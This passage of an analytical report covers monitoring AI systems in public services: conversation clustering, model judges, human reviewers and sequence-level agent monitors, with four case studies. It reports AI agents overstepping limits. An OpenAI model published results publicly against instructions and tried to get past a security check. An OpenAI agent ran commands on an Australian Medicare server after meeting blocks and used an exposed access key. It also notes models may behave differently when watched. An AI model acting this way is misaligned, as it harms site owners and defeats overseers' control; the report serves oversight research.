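Complaints cost the agency little to collect and sometimes reveal errors that no one thought to test for. But they are a poor measure of how often errors occur. A claimant who is wrongly told she is not entitled has no reason to complain if she believes it. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report problems because it is too much trouble or because they do not know they can.

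Overturned decisions are stronger evidence about individual cases, because a reviewer or tribunal has examined the facts. But they arrive months late and only cover people who appealed. A tribunal may also overturn a decision because of new evidence that neither the assistant nor the caseworker had. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should check the original conversation if it still has the record. If the assistant was at fault, the agency should search for similar conversations and add the question to its nightly test.

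### Clio and the analysis of whole conversations

Sampling and replaying work best when the agency already knows what to look for. To find unexpected uses and problems, a developer or agency can have a language model summarise large numbers of conversations and group the summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, and much of the later work builds on it. Anthropic developed the system to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations.

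Suppose a widow tells a chatbot her name, says that her husband died in May and asks what payments she can get. A system like Clio would process her conversation in these steps:

1. A model writes a short summary without private details, such as "asks about payments after the death of a spouse". The system also records other attributes, such as the language and the number of turns.
2. A second model converts the summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
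3. An algorithm called k-means puts nearby summaries into clusters.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
7. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories for analysts to explore.

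Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at those prices the benefits agency could process a month's traffic for about $100.

Clio was tested on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 known topics. It assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

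To test privacy, an automated checker examined 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. These are good results, but Anthropic produced them itself, and its own models wrote the test conversations and did much of the checking. The 94% figure also measures only whether Clio identified the topic, not whether Claude's answers were correct.

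Clio can still reveal some kinds of bad behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety filters with a separate model's ratings, cluster by cluster, and found that the filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also found a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. A reviewer reading those conversations one at a time would have found none that broke the rules. For this safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

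Finding such patterns requires storing conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped offering immediate deletion for its most capable models and now keeps data for 30 days, because the most sophisticated misuse is spread across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic has not claimed that detection requires exactly 30 days. The benefits agency would need to keep at least some records much longer to investigate an appeal decided six months after the conversation.

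Clustering loses much detail. If the assistant gave 40 widows the wrong advice in a month, their conversations might be grouped into a large cluster about bereavement payments or fall below the minimum cluster size. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, cannot prove that something did not happen, and does not show what people did after the conversation. Anthropic says this use of Clio never analyses a particular customer's behaviour, so the published results would not help the agency much either.

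In February 2025, Anthropic used Clio to study AI at work by analysing about a million conversations from one week, and planned to repeat the study every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In August 2026 Anthropic, which had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", reported on a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* names them as Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and puts each team's sample at about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions but received only aggregate results.

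Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and found its layered privacy protections insufficient. They argue that the privacy audit for the 2026 pilot did not settle whether Clio protects privacy well enough. *Urania* (2025) offers an alternative based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one contribution can change the published result. Urania adds random noise to the cluster sizes and keyword counts, and writes its descriptions from those keywords instead of from the conversations. This gives a guarantee that Clio lacks, but probably makes the results less detailed. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one person, so a claimant who used the assistant every week would have weaker protection.

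Organisations can now run a similar analysis on their own staff's conversations. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes Smart Reports, a tool that lets an employer have Claude sort a sample of staff sessions from up to 28 days by type of work and cost. The tool also identifies recurring obstacles, such as a badly configured connection to another program. Sessions that touch on health, politics, religion or union activity count only towards the totals and are not summarised. If the benefits agency's caseworkers used Claude, the reports would therefore not summarise their sessions on disability claims, where a mistake could be especially harmful to the claimant.

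## Reviewing single conversations and the actions of agents

Error rates and clusters show the benefits agency how its assistant behaves overall, but they do little to help a claimant who received dangerous advice this morning. The agency first has to find her conversation among more than 6,000 that day. In practice, software has to check every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

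### One conversation through the review system

Suppose a man writes to an agency's assistant that he can't cope with the forms any more. The assistant replies that he can withdraw his claim by ticking a box, although he depends on the payment. A simple filter searches the exchange for fixed patterns, such as threats or account numbers, and finds none. A model judge, a language model that grades or flags another system's output, then assesses the exchange against the agency's written criteria. It returns a score of 0.82 for serious harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

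The agency has set two thresholds. Above 0.95, the software blocks the answer and offers the claimant a phone call. Between 0.6 and 0.95, it sends the answer and queues the conversation for review. A caseworker reads the man's conversation that afternoon, agrees with the judge and phones him before he withdraws. The vendor then adds a standing instruction to explain the consequences whenever withdrawal comes up. If caseworkers had kept dismissing such flags as harmless, the agency might have raised the lower threshold or rewritten the judge's criteria.

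Blocking prevents the harm, but every mistaken block denies someone a correct answer. Flagging doesn't withhold correct answers, but it leaves the claimant with bad advice until a caseworker reaches the conversation. Flagging also works only if somebody has decided what happens next, and participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was often unclear.

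### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the month's 200,000 conversations is harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

harmful conversations flagged = 200 × 0.90 = 180

false alarms = 199,800 × 0.01 = 1,998

share of flags that are right = 180 / 2,178 ≈ 8%

At three minutes per flag, the caseworkers would spend about 109 hours a month reading flags, and roughly eleven in twelve would be false alarms. This is the base-rate problem: harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false alarms than real cases. On a test set in which half the conversations were harmful, 99% of the same judge's flags would be right. An agency should therefore ask a vendor what share of conversations were harmful in the test behind any accuracy figure.

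Raising the threshold would shorten the queue, but the judge would miss more harm. Alternatively, a second, slower judge could reread the flagged conversations before a person sees them. If it keeps 90% of the harmful ones, the benefit depends on how many false alarms it clears.

| Set-up | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
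| One judge | 180 | 20 | 1,998 | 8% | 109 hours |
| Second judge clears 95% of false alarms | 162 | 38 | 100 | 62% | 13 hours |
| Second judge clears 50% of false alarms | 162 | 38 | 999 | 14% | 58 hours |

The second judge never receives the 20 harmful conversations that the first one missed, and it discards 18 more. The agency would learn about these 38 only from complaints or from a random sample of unflagged conversations.

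The worry in the last row is realistic because model judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three of the cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. All five graded the same 5,003 items, which people had already rated. On the rating-scale items that one decision model got most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

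Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people had often disagreed about the same items. Still, when Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending a decision model's uncertain cases to one of these language models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The main gain was that cost fell by more than half on most of the benchmarks. Before paying for a second judge, the benefits agency should test both judges on the same conversations and count how many false alarms they share.

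Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage judge in a live product, the programming agent Claude Code. The judge decides whether the agent's riskier actions can go ahead without the user's approval. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and tends to block. The second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's use of the agent, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share missed with both stages could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

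These rates come from programming commands and may not hold for benefit questions. If they did, the first stage alone would produce about 17,000 flags a month for the agency. Both stages together would produce just under 1,000, and five in six of those would still be false alarms.

The first stage can use even less computing power. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several experiments with probes that pass doubtful cases to a language model. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. An agency that rents its model from a developer would probably need the developer to run them.

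### How well model judges agree with people

To find out how often its judge is right, the agency can have caseworkers grade some of the same conversations. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading. If 98% of the assistant's answers are right, a judge that approved every answer would agree with the caseworkers 98% of the time without finding a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

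κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For the judge that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.98, so kappa is 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three public benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgements. On a benchmark where judges pick the better of two chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out. On another benchmark, whose questions have correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and a model that ranked fifth on the first benchmark ranked twentieth. A judge's place on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how it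 would handle benefit rules.

Tests on legal questions are closer to the agency's work. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of answers (a kappa of 0.74). The judge rejected 10.8% of answers that the raters accepted, sometimes because an answer was correct but lacked detail, and accepted only 0.9% that the raters rejected. A judge this strict is useful for finding errors but overstates how common they are. It marked 38% of answers wrong, compared with 28% for the raters. The raters also had the official answers, which the benefits agency often would not have.

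Model judges may do worse on text that a model wrote. *BenGER* (2026) had model judges and human reviewers grade solutions to problems in German law. Measured against one expert's grades, a judge built on GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but failed it on solutions written by models. The correlation between judge and human grades for whether the result was correct was 0.76 on the human-written solutions and 0.62 on the model-written ones. A model writes all of the benefits assistant's answers, so an agency that tested its judge only on caseworkers' old letters could be too confident in it.

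Specific grading criteria seem to help. *BenGER* found the closest agreement where the criteria were structured. In *SecRespond* (2026), model judges graded AI agents' responses to cyberattacks against detailed checkpoints, and their scores agreed with a security expert's at a weighted kappa of 0.94, though the comparison covered only one expert and 60 checkpoints. Still, a judge can surely grade "Did the answer give the current savings limit?" more consistently than "Was the answer helpful?"

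Researchers have also measured several biases in model judges:

- **Order.** Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears in a pair. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts every time they ran but had a strong bias of this kind, so consistency is no proof of accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by having the judge score each answer separately, as the benefits agency would.
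- **Length.** Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found them more sensitive to length than to order.
- **Self-preference.** The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own outputs higher. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared one judge's leniency towards GPT and Claude models and found a difference of 0.18 points, which could be chance (p = 0.07).

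The agency could reduce self-preference by choosing a judge from a different developer than the assistant's. The judge's errors would still not be independent of the assistant's, because models from different companies often made the same mistakes in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

### The people who review the flags

Human reviewers miss problems too, especially when most of what they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic judge blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

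Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and nobody had told them to look for danger, so caseworkers whose job is to find harmful advice would probably do better. The decline over a session is still worrying for an agency whose reviewers would face eleven false alarms for every real case.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans contain more to disagree with, but people may also pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The benefits agency could limit how many flags each caseworker reads in a sitting and add invented harmful conversations to the queue to check whether anyone notices them.

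Staff numbers are also a constraint. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that people will be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring as systems grow. Their report leaves open the question of how to combine automated and human checks.

### Why agents need review of whole sequences

A judge that reads one answer at a time can miss harm when the assistant acts through tools. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to send a decision letter on a couple's joint claim. One page of the case file records that the woman has left her partner and is keeping her new address secret from him. The letter template prints the claimant's current address, and the settings for joint claims send a copy to each partner. The assistant has permission to read the file, fill in the template and send the letter. Each step looks routine, but together they reveal the woman's new address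 to the partner she left.

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screens, defines this kind of harm formally. I is the instruction, and o₁ to oₙ are the screens the agent sees:

harm(I) = false

harm(oᵢ) = false, for every i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

A reviewer who checked only the instruction or any single screen would find nothing wrong. Every task in *SEAM* also has a harmless version with one fact changed, such as a template that leaves out the address. An agency could test its monitor with similar pairs, because a monitor that stops both the harmful letter and the harmless one has not detected what makes the first dangerous.

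OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, it had been instructed to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but it followed the instructions for its task and published them on a public GitHub page. In another, it took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but led towards an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model.

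The company then turned these incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the model seems to be crossing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

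This is good evidence that checks on single actions were not enough, but weaker evidence that the new monitor works well, because OpenAI gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or number of replays. The test also covered known incidents, so it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI is also lenient in what it counts as low severity, which includes a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and that failed only because it timed out.

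A monitor for agents also has to judge what the user agreed to. In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, its judge had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a claimant who asks the benefits assistant to "sort out my claim" has not agreed to withdraw it. This is harder to judge when one agent delegates work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore runs its judge when the first agent hands over the work and again when the results come back.

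Long sequences of actions are slow to read, so reviewers may rely on a summary written by a model. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) warns that its automatic evaluator can describe actions that never happened, and tells human reviewers to check each described action against the record. The benefits agency would have to keep the full list of tool calls to make this check possible, even if caseworkers normally read only the summary.

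Deciding when to raise an alarm is also difficult. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a test case in which a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The benchmark labelled the agent's conduct unsafe because it acted without authorisation, but two harmful-content filters passed it. Monitoring each step could raise an alarm sooner, but an early alarm may reflect the user's request rather than anything the agent has done, and the same signs appear in runs where the agent goes on to refuse. A sensible point to pause the benefits assistant is just before a step that is hard to undo, such as posting the letter.

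### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or a model judge can read this text for signs of trouble. It can show why a model did something, which a list of actions often cannot. If the benefits assistant opens a neighbour's case file, its reasoning might show that it confused two similar names, or that it opened the file to compare the two payments. The agency would fix the first problem in the search tool and the second in the standing instructions.

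In one of the incidents at OpenAI, the model wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past a security check.

Anthropic hides the agent's text from the judge that approves actions in Claude Code, because a persuasive explanation could lead the judge to a bad decision. When its engineers included the agent's messages and tool results, the judge did worse on a test of actions that users had not wanted. Anthropic considers this check, which can stop a harmful step whatever the agent's reasoning looks like, complementary to separate monitoring of the reasoning, which can reveal a bad intention behind steps that look harmless.

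A model's written reasoning is also text it generates, so it may leave out things that influenced the result. Rao and colleagues cite work that calls monitoring this reasoning promising but says researchers still have to find the best ways to build and use such monitoring. The same work suggests that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep agents easy to monitor. Capable models may also behave differently when someone is watching them.

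The agency may not receive the assistant's reasoning, since Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into reasoning among the gaps in current monitoring. If it does, alarming reasoning is a good reason to investigate an action. Even when the reasoning looks harmless, the caseworker still has to compare what the assistant did with what the claimant asked for.

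## What past failures show about each kind of record

The benefits assistant is invented, but public bodies have had failures similar to those described so far. Four of them, in Michigan, New York, the United Kingdom and Australia, left enough evidence to work out what went wrong, which record revealed it, who found it and how long that took.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system that looked for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefit. MiDAS applied fixed rules, not a language model, to data from claimants and employers, and it could issue a finding of fraud without any staff member reading the case. According to claimants in a federal lawsuit, a mismatch in the data triggered a questionnaire, and a person who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding automatically.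 The penalty could be four times the disputed sum.

The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined some of them, it found that 93% were wrong. The agency finished a larger review in August 2017, which found errors in 85% of about 40,000 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement therefore did not guarantee a correct finding. The gap between the two rates does not measure exactly how much staff helped, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

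These percentages are shares of the accusations, not of all claims. In the earlier example of a model judge, only 8% of flags were right, and caseworkers spent their time clearing the rest. Michigan's first batch was about as bad, with 7% right, but there each flag served as the decision.

Ordinary server logs would have shown MiDAS running, processing claims and sending notices. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the Detroit Free Press obtained through an information request. They point to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. An engineer might have noticed this fault in the logs by comparing the number of records sent with the number loaded. But that comparison would not have shown which claimants were wrongly accused. To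 find them, reviewers needed case records showing the data MiDAS held on each person, the rule it applied and the finding it made.

Some of the errors were detectable without judging anyone's honesty. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explains in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update on its review, that a fraud decision cannot stand unless there was an overpayment. A weekly search for fraud findings with no valid overpayment would have taken little effort and could have found many of these cases.

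The agency's payment records, by contrast, would have badly understated the problem. The agency owed refunds, totaling $722,093, in only 13% of the fraud cases it had reversed by then. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. A person can have a false fraud finding and an unpaid bill for two years without making a payment that the records would show.

People outside the agency did much to expose this. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, a claimant advocate whom Governor Gretchen Whitmer put in charge of the agency in 2019. Claimants also sued, and in 2017 the state agreed to broad reforms. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people whose right to due process the agency had violated could seek money from the state. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, nearly nine years after the system's launch. It had taken about three years from the launch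 to publish an error rate.

Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed the system to operate without human oversight, so the lack of review was not the result of someone disabling a safeguard.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI services, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Of the four cases, it is the closest to the benefits assistant. In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was advising people to break the law. It told landlords that they did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, although the city bans such discrimination with few exceptions. It also said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which the city had prohibited since 2020.

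A web log of these conversations would have contained successful requests and normal response times. The journalists found the errors by asking questions whose answers they could look up and keeping the replies. They didn't need access to the city's systems because the public chat page showed them both the input and the output.

Ten of The Markup's staff also asked the same question about housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer. This is a small version of the nightly replay of fixed questions. If the chatbot had got that question wrong less than 74% of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers out of ten would have been less than 1 in 20. The journalists could therefore be fairly sure that the wrong answers were not just bad luck with a chatbot that usually got the question right. But they tested only one question at one time, so their result doesn't give an error rate for the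 chatbot as a whole. They also could not tell why the answer was wrong without the city's full behaviour records.

The city could have run the same test before launch, or at any time in the next five months, using a list of a few dozen well-known rules. It may have done so privately, or collected complaints, but if so, the errors had still not been fixed when the journalists ran their test.

After the errors were published, Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was wrong in some areas but kept it running as a pilot, and the city strengthened the warnings on the page. A warning that answers may be wrong is of limited use to a shop owner who came to the site because she did not know the rule. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut the chatbot down, calling it practically unusable and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. It had taken five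 months for someone to publish the errors and another 22 for the city to decide to close the service.

### The UK's fraud model

The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan that covers the wait for the first payment, so applicants often need it quickly. Like MiDAS, the system is not a language model. It scores the requests and refers risky ones to staff, who make the decision.

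In February 2024 an internal "fairness analysis" of the model by the department found a statistically significant disparity in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. That summer the department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision. The public learned of the analysis in December 2024, when the Guardian reported on documents the department had released after a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

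Even a complete log of a single referral could not have revealed the disparity. Suppose the model scores 10,000 requests from people under 35 and 10,000 from people over 55, and 9,800 in each group are honest. It wrongly refers 150 of the honest younger people and 450 of the honest older ones.

under 35: 150 / 9,800 ≈ 1.5%

over 55: 450 / 9,800 ≈ 4.6%

An honest older person is three times as likely to face an investigation. Yet each of the 600 entries would look the same, with a request, a score above the threshold and a referral. To see the pattern, someone has to join the referrals to the claimants' characteristics and the results of the investigations. The department would also have to investigate a random sample of the requests that the model passed to find out how many honest people were in each group.

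The National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported in 2023 that the department's ability to test for unfair effects was limited, partly because claimants did not always answer optional questions about their background. The documents released in 2024 show that the department had not analysed the model's effects by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, among other characteristics, so the absence of a finding about race was not evidence that the model treated racial groups alike.

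A disparity in outcomes does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. If fraud is more common in one group, a model that works well will refer more of that group's members, and whether that is acceptable depends on the definition of fairness, as in the dispute over COMPAS. The department's point about human decisions has some merit, because staff can clear an honest claimant, but she waits for her money in the meantime. In Michigan, nearly half of the findings that involved staff were wrong.

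In this case the agency found the problem itself, through a purpose-built statistical study, but nobody outside could read even a summary until ten months later. In January 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand how machine learning affected claimants, or to reassure them that it would not treat them unfairly.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

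The Australian case differs from the other three because the government did not deploy the AI system. An agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, got into a government website.

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures from the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion between about 4 and 5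 a.m. on 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI's email to the government, which Information Age quotes, is the best public account of what the agent did. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

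OpenAI's own records led to the discovery. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

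The slowest part came before anyone looked, and the next slowest before anyone told the government:

| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
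| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The government announces the incident | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI reported the incident by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, which the security team checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of it until nine days after the email. OpenAI was not obliged to report it, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify.

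Each side's records would show different parts of the intrusion. OpenAI's contained the task, the refusals the agent met and its next steps, so they could show that a model looking for a statistic had kept going after a refusal. The portal's logs could normally show the requests, and a log of file changes could show the new test file. Security tools can detect things like an unusual command in a request to a statistics page, so infrastructure logs might well have revealed this intrusion, unlike the wrong advice in New York. But they would not have shown that the visitor was an AI agent with a harmless assignment.

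It is still unclear why the government's systems missed the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has since released and accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that it did not release the findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the portal logged too little or nobody was checking the logs. A server that kept its logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries before OpenAI's email arrived, while the six months that US agencies must keep logs searchable would have been enough.

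The missing records also made it possible to dispute whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found in archived copies of the site that its own code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. Albanese described an agent that met repeated blocks and found a way around them. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote. OpenAI's email makes the innocent explanation harder to defend, because running instructions on a server and creating a file there go well beyond opening a page. But the email is OpenAI's summary of its own records, and nobody outside the company can compare it with the full sequence of requests.

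That comparison would be useful because accounts of the incident differ. The email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the iTnews headline was *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*.

The first official account of the other websites involved was also too reassuring. When the government announced the incident, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contact with three other services, including the Victorian Department of Health, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar reports that OpenAI later disclosed that agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey figures. If the key was valid, the system's access log would probably have recorded the request as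 authorised, as when the benefits assistant opened the neighbour's file.

OpenAI has since changed how it uses its records. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in training in real time and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this monitoring had enabled the company to warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI had also decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident, so monitoring alone does not explain the faster warning. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts, and the result is hard for anyone else to check.

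### How far four cases go

| Case | Could infrastructure logs have shown it? | Record that showed it | Who found it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | In part: the failed data import, not the false findings | Case files, reviewed again | Claimants and their advocates, then the state | About 3 years from launch to a published error rate |
| New York | No | Questions and answers the journalists saved | Journalists | 5 months from launch to publication |
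| United Kingdom | No | A statistical comparison of groups | The department; a charity obtained the analysis | 10 months from analysis to publication |
| Australia | Probably, if the portal kept suitable logs | The agent's recorded actions | OpenAI | 54 days to discovery, 83 to notification |

The New York and UK cases confirm that a system in a real service can misbehave even when it is secure and working. The Australian case shows why ordinary security logs are needed as well, because the government needs its own evidence to check what a foreign company tells it.

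These cases don't show how often public AI systems fail or who usually finds the failures. They became well known because journalists, lawyers or politicians made them public. Mistakes that an agency's own reviewers catch and fix quickly rarely make the news, so a list of scandals overstates the importance of outsiders and understates how well internal monitoring works. Two of the four systems also used older technology than the benefits assistant, and the fourth was never a public service.

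The evidence is mixed on whether better records would have prevented the harm. Earlier review of Michigan's case files would very likely have spared thousands of people a false accusation. But New York kept its chatbot online for almost two years after the errors were on the front page, and the UK department already had its analysis when it was telling the public not to worry. In both places somebody had the evidence, but the people with the power to act on it were slow to do so.

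## Whether behaviour monitoring should be separate from the security team

Most agencies already have a security team that collects logs, investigates alerts and responds to incidents at night. The simplest arrangement would be to give that team the behaviour records too. The argument for a separate team has three premises. The first is that an AI system can do serious harm while every security control is working. The second is that recognising that harm takes knowledge of the law, the service and the model. The third is that people whose managers judge them on breaches and uptime, or on the AI system's success, have little reason to look for it. Each premise is largely right but faces a serious objection.

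### Harm without a breach

New York's chatbot gave unlawful advice, and the UK's fraud model treated groups differently. Neither case involved an intruder or an outage, so a security team that followed its procedures would have had nothing to investigate.

Security staff can reply that they need the behaviour records because many attacks on AI systems show up only in behaviour. For example, when an uploaded letter hides an instruction to mark a claim as urgent, the visible sign is an odd tool call. Rao and colleagues also include deceptive behaviour in security monitoring, such as a model that cooperates only while someone is watching. One participant in NIST's workshops found it unclear where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional vulnerability. The confusion is understandable, because a claim wrongly marked as urgent could result from an attack, a careless edit to the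 standing instructions or an ordinary model error, and the alert alone may not show which.

This is a good reason to give both teams the same records, but a weaker reason to leave all the judging to security staff. A security analyst has done her job once she establishes that nobody tampered with the assistant, even if it gave the claimant the wrong answer.

### Expertise and cost

Suppose the assistant tells a student with children that she cannot claim because she is in full-time education. A reviewer will spot the mistake only if he knows the rules make an exception for students with children. To explain why the assistant made it, someone has to understand the search program and the model. Security staff rarely know the benefit rules, and Rao and colleagues cite research warning that organisations may lack the expertise even to identify attacks on AI. A security team that took on this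 work would therefore have to hire or train people anyway.

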